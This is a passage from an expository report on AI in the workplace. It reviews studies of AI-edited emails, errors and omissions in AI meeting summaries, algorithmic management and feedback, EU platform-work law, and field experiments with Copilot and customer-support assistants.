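Once an objection reaches a colleague, it still has to persuade them. In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, a study presented to the Cognitive Science Society in 2025, Karabelnicoff and Madsen tested whether disclosing AI editing makes persuasion harder. They analysed responses from 232 professionals who read emails in which one employee of an invented marketing agency advised another. People had written all the emails, but half the participants saw them with the note "(Edited by ChatGPT)" at the end. Before and after reading the advice, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the recipient was to follow it.

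The note made the advice about 7 points less persuasive. Using data instead of personal opinion added about 19 points, and a knowledgeable, helpful sender added about 21. The note didn't detectably change how much weight people gave to either. By this estimate, an email that supports its argument with data and discloses ChatGPT would still be about 12 points more persuasive than one that relies on opinion and doesn't disclose it. Attaching the test results should therefore matter more to the employee's case than whether he admits that ChatGPT tidied his prose.

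However, participants predicted how someone else would react to advice that person had requested. The manager has not asked the employee for his opinion on the date, and she may dislike hearing it. Karabelnicoff and Madsen also measured persuasion, not whether the advice was right, so the study can't show whether the lower persuasiveness of AI-edited emails helps or harms decisions.

AI could also discourage people from raising objections at all. *AI Makes Us Sound Better and Communicate Worse* (Barry, 2026) reports research by Quantum Connections, a leadership advisory firm, which found that the most frequent AI users at work were more likely to say that difficult conversations aren't worth the effort. Barry suggests that people who leave easy exchanges to AI get less practice for hard ones. It is also possible that people who already dislike confrontation are keener to let a chatbot write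 for them. The evidence is weak because the article gives no details of the firm's method.

None of these experiments followed a real team through a disagreement and then checked whether it made a good decision. Researchers could start in a laboratory, with a task that has a right answer. Each team would choose one of three suppliers, and each member would know different facts about them. The team could identify the best supplier only if members shared facts that counted against the boss's favourite. The boss would control the other members' bonuses, and half of the teams, chosen at random, would have a chatbot that made their messages more tactful. If tact helps people to speak up, the teams with the chatbot should mention more of these facts and choose the best supplier more often. If it mainly makes objections less clear, they should report a more pleasant discussion and choose the boss's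 favourite.

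## What AI summaries leave out of a discussion

An AI summary can omit an objection even when everyone in the meeting heard it. Suppose the manager's team discusses the 1 March launch on a video call. The employee who tests the product says he is fine with the date if the pump passes a cold-weather test. Twenty minutes later, the manager asks whether everyone is happy with 1 March, and he answers, "Yes, as I said." An AI notetaker then emails the team a summary that lists the decision "The team agreed to launch on 1 March" and, further down, the task "Run the cold-weather test". Both lines have some basis in what people said, but the summary leaves out that he agreed to the date only if the pump passed the test.

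### From speech to action items

*Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, 2023) describes how one such system works. Speech recognition produces a transcript with each remark under its speaker's name. One model processes the remarks about ten at a time and picks out key points and tasks. A second model rewrites each of these in the third person so that it makes sense on its own. For example, when Serena says "I will finish this by Friday", the model has to infer from the context what "this" refers to, and writes that Serena will finish the slides by Friday.

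The rewriting model could take in only about 380 words of context, or two to three minutes of talk, so its input would not have included a condition stated twenty minutes earlier. Newer models can process a whole transcript at once, but their summaries still have to leave things out. The condition could get lost at any stage.

| Stage | What could go wrong in the launch meeting |
|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | The software misses the word "if" |
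| Labelling speakers | It attributes the condition to a colleague |
| Selecting key points | It picks the later "yes" and skips the condition |
| Rewriting | "Yes, as I said" becomes "The team agreed" |
| Listing tasks | The test appears without its link to the launch date |

An email summariser avoids the first two problems, because an email thread already consists of text with names attached.

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that a language model can still produce a useful summary from a transcript with some wrong words and speaker labels. But a model that fills gaps by inference can also infer too much. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" for conclusions that a model draws from indirect evidence in a conversation. One example would be a summary that reports unconditional agreement when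 the person only said "yes" or stayed silent.

### How the lost condition affects accountability

Suppose the pump fails the test on 20 February. The employee enters the result in the test log and assumes the launch is off. The manager remembers only the summary, sees that he has completed his task, and ships the product. When it fails, her director asks who knew about the pump. According to the summary, the employee agreed to the date, and he also ran the test.

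In Bovens's terms, the director is the forum, and he is about to judge the employee on a wrong account of the facts. The employee can explain that he agreed only on one condition. The manager can reply that he received the summary and didn't object, so his silence now looks like a second agreement. Without the summary, the director would have had to weigh the employee's memory against the manager's, but now he has what looks like a neutral document supporting the manager, although she did nothing to falsify it.

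### How often summaries go wrong

*What's under the hood* (2024) classifies errors in meeting summaries, distinguishing total omission, where a topic is missing, from insufficient detail, where the summary mentions the topic but not the substance of the discussion. The lost condition is an error of the second type, which is probably harder to spot because someone who checks whether the summary covers the launch date will find that it does.

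*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) measured error rates by having trained annotators check 192 conversation summaries written by the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B.

| Error | Share of summaries with at least one |
|---|---|
| Invented, altered or wrongly connected information | 70.3% |
| A whole turn in the conversation left out | 29.7% |
| Turns in the wrong order or credited to the wrong speaker | about 24% |
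| A speaker's claim presented as fact | 20.8% |

The first figure sounds worse than it is because it includes the third row and minor additions, such as a guess at why someone asked a question. A given type of error also usually affected only one sentence of a summary. The summaries most often left out turns from the middle of a conversation.

The last row matters most for accountability. If a colleague says a supplier will deliver on Friday, and the summary reads "The supplier will deliver on Friday", readers won't know whom to ask if the delivery doesn't come.

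These rates are only a rough guide to office meetings. Ramnath and colleagues used written chats of 4 to 20 turns between one person and an AI assistant. An hour-long meeting has more speakers and more material to leave out, and its transcript contains speech recognition errors. However, models newer than Llama 3.3 may make fewer mistakes.

Summaries can also broaden a speaker's claim. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* describes a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee of 4,900 AI summaries of scientific research. The odds that a summary overgeneralised the findings were about five times as high for chatbots as for human experts. Asking the chatbots to be accurate roughly doubled the chance of overgeneralisation, and newer models did worse than older ones.

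A meeting differs greatly from a scientific paper, but the same error in a meeting summary could hurt an employee who raises an objection. If he reports that the pump failed twice at −10°C and the summary reads "The pump fails in cold weather", a colleague can use a single successful test at −2°C to refute a broader claim that the employee never made.

### Whether minority views survive

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether AI summaries represent minority opinions worse than majority ones, using 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one part of the study, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life, and asked each person whether their view differed from most people's. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the summaries captured each opinion.

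People who thought they were in the minority got lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The 0.08 gap is similar to the difference between the best and worst models on this measure. When the researchers used software to find opinions with unusual content, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority doesn't explain the result.

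The two methods mostly picked out different people. Many of those who felt they were in the minority held fairly common views but wrote hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". A junior employee might well phrase an objection to his manager the same way. However, another AI model did the scoring. The researchers had trained it on people's ratings of summaries, but its scores correlated with those ratings at only about 0.48. If the model tends to mark down hesitant or unusual opinions, the true gaps are smaller.

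A summary of a poll of 1,000 strangers can reasonably give little space to a rare opinion, but in a team meeting of five, the one person who disagrees may be the only one who has seen the test results.

Developers can reduce these omissions. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a method in which the model works out how common each opinion is before writing the summary. This helps larger models cover minority views but works less reliably in smaller ones. Letting group members criticise a draft, as the Habermas Machine does, can also help.

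### Who corrects the record

Few workplace notetakers include a step for participants to critique the summary, so errors are corrected only if someone makes the effort. Asthana and colleagues watched seven Microsoft employees use AI recaps of their own recent meetings. The models were much weaker than today's, but how the employees handled the errors is still informative.

Six of the seven participants were comfortable adding to or changing a recap even when they didn't clearly remember the meeting. Adding something the AI had missed was harder. Four managed to add a note or task, but three of them had to go back to the transcript to think of one. Readers can see a wrong sentence and correct it, but nothing in the recap shows them what is missing. One participant noticed that the recap left out a long discussion that ended in a decision to use a smaller dataset, but that participant had been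 at the meeting and knew what to look for.

People were more nervous about deleting things, and one participant worried about removing something that mattered to a colleague. Nobody in the study had a reason to argue over the wording, since most of the meetings were research updates between interns and mentors. In a dispute over the launch, the manager might be just as comfortable editing from an imperfect memory, and the employee might hesitate to restore her version.

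People may also miss errors in how an AI describes their own intentions. *Are We On Track?* (2025) studied AI tools that display a meeting's goals during the meeting. Six participants at first believed the AI had described their goals correctly, and found discrepancies only when the researchers questioned them further.

People who missed the meeting can't check the summary against their memory. In a Software Finder survey of 1,000 professionals, about three in ten said they had skipped a meeting assuming AI would cover for them, but 48% named inaccuracy or lost nuance as a drawback of AI notes, according to Tech.co's *Study: Nearly a Third of Workers Have Skipped Meetings With AI*. A private summary of an email thread is even harder to correct, because the people who wrote the emails never see it.

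### Whether people hold back

Even an accurate record would be a poor one if people stopped saying what they think. In *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025* (2025), a survey by the software company Fellow.ai, 84% of users said they change how they speak when an AI notetaker is present. The figure is widely repeated, including in Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?*, which also reports leaders' worries that recording makes people less willing to challenge ideas. But the figure can't show how many people keep objections to themselves, because speaking more slowly so that the software gets the words right is also a change in how someone speaks.

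Smaller studies have mixed results. In *AutoMeet* (2025), most of the 41 people surveyed in automotive engineering would agree to be recorded if the software deleted the recording after writing the minutes. Twelve gave protecting confidential data as a reason against recording, and only four said that recording inhibits open discussion. Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann (2023), in *Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools*, interviewed 50 people and found that recording with AI analysis could make them feel either safer or less safe speaking up.

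The best evidence on how keeping a record affects behaviour in meetings predates AI notetakers and comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. Its members knew that staff taped their meetings to prepare minutes, but believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993 they learned that transcripts had survived, and the Federal Reserve soon began publishing them with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared what 19 members said in the four years before that discovery and the four years after it.

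When members debated policy, each spoke 30% more words on average but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also cited 45% more numbers, and the debate became more like a series of prepared speeches. Members' estimated likelihood of voicing dissent, based on the topics they discussed, barely changed on average. But newer members, who had more reputation to build, shifted away from dissenting language compared with experienced ones.

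Some of the average changes may have other causes. For instance, the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interjections. The comparison between newer and experienced members is more reliable because both groups sat in the same meetings.

Formal votes are harder to interpret. Figures from the Cato Institute imply that the Federal Reserve's governors dissented 204 times from 1957 to 1993 but only 4 times in the following twenty years. Dissents by the presidents of its regional banks, whose words also appeared in the transcripts, fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. Publishing the transcripts therefore can't alone explain why the governors almost stopped dissenting.

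An office recap may inhibit people more than those transcripts did, because it can reach the boss seconds after the meeting, while the transcripts reached the public five years later. It can also reach people the speaker didn't have in mind. Fortune (2026) describes AI notetakers that stayed on a call after some participants had left, recorded disparaging remarks by those who remained, and emailed the transcript to the whole team.

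Such incidents could damage trust between colleagues, though no published experiment seems to have measured by how much. Researchers have counted errors in summaries in some detail, but they have not randomly assigned AI notetakers to teams and compared how much members trust one another or how many objections they raise.

### The case for keeping a record

The interest-rate transcripts also provide the best argument for recording. In the first part of each meeting, when members gave their views of the economy, newer members used more figures and covered more topics than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. The others, especially the chairman, Alan Greenspan, then took up the newer members' topics more often. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as strong as the harm from conformity. An employee who knows that software is recording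 him may be less likely to interrupt with a half-formed doubt, but he may also come better prepared, for example by bringing test results.

A shared record can help the less powerful side too. Five of the seven employees in Asthana and colleagues' study wanted to edit the notes together, so that everyone could see the tasks and how they depended on one another. One suggested notifying people by email about the notes that concerned them, to increase accountability. If the launch team had edited its notes together, the employee could have written "only if the pump passes" next to the date, and the manager would have had to object openly or accept it.

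Asthana and colleagues also tested a version of the recap that linked each summary to the part of the transcript it came from. Five people used these links to follow discussions and see who had said what. This is much better for accountability than a summary alone, because a director could click on "The team agreed" and find the employee's condition.

However, the law firm Linklaters recommends keeping transcripts for as short a time as possible, unless there is a duty to preserve them. *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports lawyers' fears that sharing a confidential conversation with a notetaker could let a court obtain it. Deleting transcripts may also make people more willing to talk, as the engineers' answers suggest. But if a firm deletes the transcript and keeps the summary, it loses the evidence of any error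 in the summary. A firm could avoid this by asking everyone named in a decision to confirm the summary's wording before it deletes the transcript, while the employee can still prove that he said "if".

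## Algorithms that manage workers and give them feedback

A warehouse worker who thinks her performance score is wrong may find that her supervisor knows no more about it than she does, because software calculated it. That can make the score harder to dispute than a meeting summary, which an employee can take up with a manager who was in the meeting.

The best-known experiments on algorithmic management date from 2020 to 2024. They used systems much simpler than today's chatbots, or only described such systems to participants, so they are better evidence of how people react to a software manager than of how well one could perform today.

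### What the software takes over

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use algorithms to control work. It identifies six methods, which correspond to three traditional jobs of a manager.

| Manager's job | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Recommends | A crisis helpline's software decides which texts volunteers should answer first |
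| Directing | Restricts | Uber's app hid a passenger's destination until the driver accepted the ride |
| Evaluating | Records | Trucking software logs each driver's speed, braking and idling |
| Evaluating | Rates | A firm combines ratings from managers, peers and clients into one score per contractor |
| Disciplining | Replaces | Ride-hailing platforms remove drivers whose ratings are too low |
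| Disciplining | Rewards | Software gives game-like rewards as soon as a worker does what the employer wants |

Software can do some management tasks better than a person. Analysis by a text helpline's software showed that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times as likely as "suicide" to predict that a texter needed emergency aid. Putting messages with such words first helped cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39.

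Software that manages workers is common. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 middle managers. According to the OECD's summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. But the definition includes programs that only record working hours and use no AI. In the four European countries, only 35% of firms used tools that evaluate workers.

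Among managers who used the tools, 60% said their own decisions had improved. Their most common concern, raised by 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong. In addition, 27% said they couldn't follow the tools' logic, although workers would normally ask their managers to explain a decision.

### One score, from scanner to appeal

Kellogg and colleagues describe a warehouse where handheld scanners recorded small details of each worker's behaviour, such as arriving late or searching the wrong bin. A program turned these records into a score and alerted a manager to correct any worker whose score stayed low.

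Suppose the scanner sends a worker to a bin for a kettle that a colleague has put elsewhere. She searches for 40 seconds, and the scanner records the search but not the reason for it. After a month of misplaced stock, her manager receives an alert and tells her to speed up. She replies that the items weren't there, but he can't tell from the score whether she is right.

To appeal, she would have to know that the searches counted against her, obtain the records, and find someone with the power to change the score. Kellogg and colleagues say this is difficult because employers and suppliers often keep their systems secret, most workers lack the technical knowledge to question them, and even specialists may be unable to say why a machine-learning model produced a particular result. In Bovens's terms, nobody has to explain the score to her, although she has to explain her conduct to her manager.

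A ride-hailing driver may not have a manager to argue with. Suppose a platform removes drivers who average below 4.6 stars over their last 100 trips, and a driver has 4.62. If a passenger annoyed by a traffic jam gives her one star, and that rating replaces an earlier five, her average drops to 4.58 and she loses her work. The passenger never has to justify the rating, as a manager might. On some platforms, workers never manage to speak to a human manager.

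### Feedback that works better than people think

Performance feedback is closer to the messages that managers now draft with chatbots. In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021), Tong, Jia and colleagues studied 265 new debt collectors at a large financial company in Asia, who each made 100 calls a day. Every day, either an AI system or one of six experienced managers checked five of each collector's calls and emailed the collector a list of mistakes and suggestions for better wording.

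The company also told collectors, at random, that their feedback came from "the AI feedback system" or from a manager, whether or not this was true. The experiment could therefore separate the effect of better feedback from the effect of being told who wrote it. The table shows how much each group collected per person per day, in US dollars at the study's exchange rate.

| Who wrote the feedback | Who collectors thought wrote it | Collected per day | Change from previous month |
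|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | $1,598 | +$258 |
| AI | A manager | $1,694 | +$330 |
| A manager | AI | $1,425 | +$54 |
| A manager | A manager | $1,495 | +$130 |

On average, collectors who received the AI's feedback brought in 12.9% more than those who received a manager's. But collectors who believed their feedback came from AI brought in 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager, regardless of its actual source.

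These results fit the first section's sum well, although they measure performance instead of trust. Based on changes from the previous month, the gain from better feedback, *G*, was $200 a day (330 − 130), and the penalty for known AI use, *P*, was $72 (330 − 258). Even when every collector knew about the AI, the company gained $128 a day per person by using it.

The AI's emails identified about 24 mistakes each, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more suggestions for fixing each mistake. But each manager had about 110 calls to check a day, or little more than four minutes per call in an eight-hour day. The experiment therefore compared AI with managers who had little time to coach each person.

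Collectors also learned less when they knew the feedback came from AI. By the fourth week, they had stopped making about 14 of the mistakes found in the first week, compared with 18 when they thought a manager had found them. In a survey afterwards, those told about the AI trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. The fear of replacement probably matters less when a manager uses a chatbot to polish an email, so the 5.4% drop may overstate the penalty in that case.

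Tong and colleagues found a smaller penalty among collectors who had been with the company longer, and they suggest giving AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to novices. But nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months, so the finding is a weak basis for advice about veterans.

The best results came from deceiving staff by putting managers' names on AI feedback, but none of the collectors found out during the month. Schilke found that trust falls more when AI use is exposed than when it is disclosed, which suggests that the advantage might disappear if staff learned of the deception.

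### Whether workers think it is fair

A worker can learn from an AI's corrections and still object if the AI decides her pay. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair*, asked 1,654 employees of an American university to judge a proposed process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Either an algorithm or a human resources team would make the decisions, based on either numbers, such as hours worked, or qualities, such as leadership and potential.

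Employees rated the algorithm's fairness at 3.35 out of 7 and the human team's at 3.52, both below the middle of the scale. This gap is small (0.11 standard deviations). A randomly chosen employee who judged the team would give a higher rating than one who judged the algorithm only about 53% of the time. The difference was slightly larger between processes that considered personal qualities, which averaged 3.58, and those that considered numbers, which averaged 3.30.

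In another of the experiments, participants estimated that an algorithm would consider more factors than managers would (7.5 on average, compared with 6.0) but give less weight to personal qualities. Harmon told Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, that people see machines as more consistent than humans but don't believe a machine can really "know" them.

Adding a person to an algorithmic decision doesn't always make it seem fairer. Newman and colleagues asked 189 people about four ways to set bonuses. When an algorithm set them and staff could adjust the result by up to 10%, participants saw the process as about as unfair as one with no human involvement. When staff decided and could consult an algorithm, participants rated it much like a purely human decision. The experiment suggests that people care more about who makes the decision than about whether a human is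 involved, though with fewer than 50 people per group, it could have missed moderate differences.

Explanations may not help much either. In an experiment with 213 students preparing for video interviews, telling them what the evaluator would look for made the process seem fairer when the evaluator was a person, but not when it was an algorithm.

Most of these participants judged a process they had only read about. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested how people react when an algorithm actually cuts their pay. They hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe three times, with ten minutes per attempt. After each attempt, a manager rated the worker beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid 0, 20 or 50 cents.

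Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager that followed rules set by people paid 18 cents, about 40% less, yet workers did not rate it as less fair overall than the human managers and reported no clear loss of motivation. A second AI manager, trained on people's judgements of gameplay videos, paid 11 cents, and workers rated it as less fair and reported less motivation.

The human managers' generosity explains much of the difference between 29 cents and 18 cents. They rated 46% of attempts as advanced, although only 31% of workers had described themselves as advanced. The first AI gave the top rating 1% of the time, but there was no clear evidence that it rated workers below their self-ratings more often than humans did.

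Workers' reactions to disappointing ratings changed most. Under a human manager, workers who were rated lower than they had rated themselves felt much less fairly treated than those who received the rating they expected. Under the first AI manager, this difference was less than half as large. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see an algorithm's decision as impersonal and so don't take a bad rating as disrespect. They warn that employers could therefore cut pay without the protests that usually restrain them.

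This would weaken accountability in a way that fairness ratings and productivity figures wouldn't show. But the evidence doesn't show that workers will accept a 40% pay cut in a real job. The experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and workers couldn't talk to each other or their manager. It was also too small to rule out a modest loss of motivation under the first AI manager, perhaps as large as the loss under the second.

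### Whether workers still help each other

An algorithm that evaluates workers may also affect how they treat colleagues. In *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*, Granulo and Caprioli (2024) report five studies with 3,153 people in total. They found that people were less inclined to help others when algorithms did a manager's work, because they came to see others more as objects.

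In the most realistic of these studies, about 1,000 gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company, guided and evaluated by either an algorithm or a person. The researchers then asked them to advise others on writing good slogans. According to the TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), workers with the algorithmic manager offered about 20% less advice, and their advice was worse. Their slogans were about as good as the other group's, so an employer who measured only output would have missed this difference.

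These workers had no existing relationship with each other, and colleagues who spend time together might behave differently. A survey of transport and logistics workers supports this. It linked algorithmic management to less helping, but the link was weaker among people who regularly socialised at work. But the survey can't show that socialising caused the difference, since more helpful people may also be more sociable.

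In a separate experiment with written scenarios, people were less willing to help when a human manager used an algorithm to evaluate performance, but not when an algorithm planned schedules. A firm could therefore use software to plan schedules without much risk to cooperation, but it can't assume that a manager's involvement makes algorithmic performance reviews harmless.

### The people who explain the output

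Often someone interprets the software's results for the people who act on them. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of how the Dutch police introduced a learning algorithm that predicted crime. Intelligence officers had the job of translating its predictions for police managers.

At first, the officers acted as messengers and passed the predictions on. Later they became interpreters and tried to explain what the predictions meant, but they could explain little because nobody could see how the algorithm had reached its predictions. Eventually the officers became curators and replaced the algorithm's predictions with their own judgements.

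This may have improved the predictions, since the officers could have had information that the algorithm lacked. But it makes accountability harder. Suppose an officer removes a street from the list of likely burglary locations because he thinks the prediction is wrong, and a burglary then happens there. His superiors may blame the algorithm for his mistake, just as they may credit it when he is right.

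The same could happen when a human resources analyst explains to managers why the software has ranked an employee as likely to leave. The managers may mistake the analyst's opinion for the software's calculation. A record of the original output and any changes to it would let them tell the difference.

People who receive unexplained recommendations don't always have the power to replace them. Kellogg and colleagues describe salespeople at a telecommunications firm whose software told them which customers to approach, without giving reasons. The salespeople worked on commission and often disagreed with the software's choices, so they only pretended to follow them. The firm eventually dismissed many of them, whereas the police officers, who also doubted an opaque system, gained influence from it.

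### The case for consistent rules

Human managers can also be opaque and unfair. A manager may give her friends the best shifts and be unable to explain why, even to herself. The OECD notes that algorithmic tools could make decisions more consistent and objective. American managers in its survey commonly thought the tools reduced bias, although managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

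Consistency can make mistakes easier to challenge as well as less frequent. Suppose 100 employees each make five reasonable requests to change shifts in a year. A careless manager refuses 25 of the 500 at random, so most of the people she refuses lose only one. A program also refuses 25, but these are all the requests from five part-time students, because it treats their class times as a sign of unreliability.

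The program is much harsher on the five students, but its refusals form a pattern that the students can find in the records, and the firm can help all five by correcting one rule. The manager's refusals have no common cause to correct. The firm can also rerun the program with one detail changed, such as the employee's student status, to see whether that detail decided the result, which it can't do with the manager's memory.

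These advantages depend on workers being able to see the records and on someone having the authority to change the rule. The data can also contain other people's prejudices. Kellogg and colleagues cite evidence that customers discriminate in online labour markets, and note that American law forbids employers to make decisions based on race but may not stop them from relying on customers' ratings. If Dong and colleagues are right, workers may also be less likely to challenge an unfair result when it comes from a machine.

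### What European law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers, a right to challenge algorithmic decisions about their work. This includes people who are self-employed.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. So the driver whose average fell to 4.58 stars could not lose her work automatically. The platform would have to give her written reasons by the day the decision took effect, and a contact person to discuss it with. If she asked for a review, the platform would have to reply with reasons within two weeks. If the decision had violated her rights, the platform would have to correct it or, if that was impossible, compensate her.

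The directive also says that the people who oversee these systems must have the training and authority to overrule them. A human reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends would not give the driver a real appeal. Newman and colleagues' bonus experiment suggests that workers would notice if a reviewer did this.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and its effect in practice now depends on the country. EU directives generally don't allow one private party to sue another directly, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline can't simply rely on this one against a platform. She still has her rights under existing national law and the EU's general data protection rules, which let people contest some fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. The European Commission can take legal action against governments that are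 late.

The directive doesn't cover the warehouse worker with the misleading score, because she works for an ordinary employer. The EU's AI Act fills only part of this gap, since it applies only to AI and many management tools use simpler software. The OECD reports active debate in Europe about broader rules on algorithmic management, including a right for workers to know when employers use it.

### When a manager still signs

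A manager who drafts feedback with a chatbot differs from an algorithmic manager because she can read the message, change it and answer for it. Some of the evidence on algorithmic managers still applies to her. The debt collectors who received AI feedback under a manager's name were in almost the same position as employees whose manager doesn't disclose using a chatbot. These collectors did better than any other group, which suggests that AI can improve the content of feedback even when a human appears to have written it.

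But the only name on the collectors' emails was "a manager in the quality control department", and those managers had no say over promotion or dismissal, so the collectors had little reason to wonder whether this person liked them. An employee reading feedback from his own manager wants to know what she thinks of him as well as how to improve.

In Dong and colleagues' experiment, some human managers received the AI's recommendations before rating workers. Workers rated by these managers felt unfairly treated when their ratings were disappointing, much as they did under human managers without AI. Having a human manager give the final rating may therefore preserve some of the protest that an algorithm suppresses. This is uncomfortable for the manager, but it helps accountability because employees who feel wronged are more likely to ask her for an explanation.

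Whether a manager can explain a rating depends on when she used the chatbot. If she decides that an employee's work was below standard and then asks the chatbot to phrase this tactfully, the judgement is hers and she can defend it. If she pastes in his sales figures, asks for a rating and softens the result slightly, she is closer to the staff who could adjust an algorithm's bonuses by 10%. Both reviews go out under her name, and the employee may not know which kind he received until he asks her to explain his rating.

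## What studies inside firms have found

The debt collectors trusted feedback less when they thought AI had written it, and a company that looked only at the money they collected would have missed this. Most studies of generative AI inside firms have the same gap, because they measure output and hours but rarely what colleagues think of one another.

### Suggested replies in customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers owned small businesses in the United States. An assistant based on GPT-3 read each chat and suggested replies, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Customers didn't see the suggestions. The assistant's developers had given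 extra weight to chats by the best agents and trained it to prefer replies that showed empathy.

The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people could train the agents to use it, so members of the same team got it at different times. This let the researchers compare each agent's change with the change among agents who didn't yet have the tool. If an agent went from resolving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5 after getting the tool, while agents without it went from 2.0 to 2.2, the researchers would attribute 0.3 problems an hour of her improvement to the tool.

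| Outcome | Before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Share of problems resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | −0.1 points (negligible) |
| Chats in which the customer asked for a manager | about 6% | down by almost a quarter |

Customers also became more polite. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the tone of their messages rose by 0.18 points, or half a standard deviation. The agents' own tone hardly changed, but it was already very positive.

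Managers chose which agents got the tool first, so the comparison could be misleading if they picked agents who were about to improve anyway. A small pilot with random assignment produced similar productivity gains, so this selection problem is less of a worry for the first row of the table than for the last.

Requests for a manager fell from about 6 in every 100 chats to about 4.5, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret as greater confidence in the agents' competence. Asking for a manager comes close to withdrawing trust. A business owner who can't run her payroll has something to lose, and if she stays with the agent, she is relying on him to fix the problem. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, confidence in an agent's competence is trust in ability. The drop in requests doesn't show whether customers thought the agents were honest or cared about them.

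Requests to speak to someone else are also an indirect measure of customers' confidence in an agent, because a customer whose problem is solved in 35 minutes may never get as far as asking. Politeness is even more ambiguous, since people are often polite to someone whose advice they intend to check. The satisfaction score, which came from a survey asking customers whether they would recommend the agent, didn't change. Customers therefore behaved differently without rating agents differently, roughly the reverse of the rating studies and trust games, where people often rated AI users lower but didn't always treat them differently.

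The customers also had little reason to suspect AI, because the rollout began two years before ChatGPT's release. The study measures *G*, the gain from better text in the first section's sum, when the chance of a penalty is close to zero. Customers who now expect a chatbot might react differently to the same replies.

The tool also made agents sound more alike. The similarity between the messages of strong and weak agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. On Freelancer.com, employers could no longer tell from better writing who would do the job well. Support customers lose less when agents sound alike, because the tool improved the weaker agents' help as well as their wording. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more problems an hour, while the best agents got slightly faster and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

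Some customers can be worse off even when the average result is good. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, compared five groups of agents. AI made three groups 6% to 13% faster and left a fourth about the same. In the fifth, replies took 9% longer, and the share of customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. Customers who return that soon probably didn't get a usable answer.

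### Email, meetings and shared documents

Support agents mostly talk to strangers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment on messages between colleagues. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms randomly gave half of 7,137 workers a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool that can summarise email threads and meetings and draft text in Outlook, Teams and Word. Microsoft's software then recorded how the workers spent their time over six months.

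| Outcome | Average before | Effect of a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email per week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email threads answered per week | 13.6 | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Hours in video meetings per week | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Hours from start to finish of a shared document | 288 | −42 | −73 |
| Hours from start to finish of a document written alone | 158 | +1 (not significant) | +1 (not significant) |

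Regular use means using Copilot in at least half the weeks. Many people with a licence used it less often, so Dillon and colleagues estimated the effect of regular use with the method Hohenstein and colleagues applied to smart replies. Judging by the email figures, a licence raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.29 ÷ 3.56). The method attributes the whole saving to regular users, so if occasional users also saved time, the true figure for regular users is below 3.6 hours.

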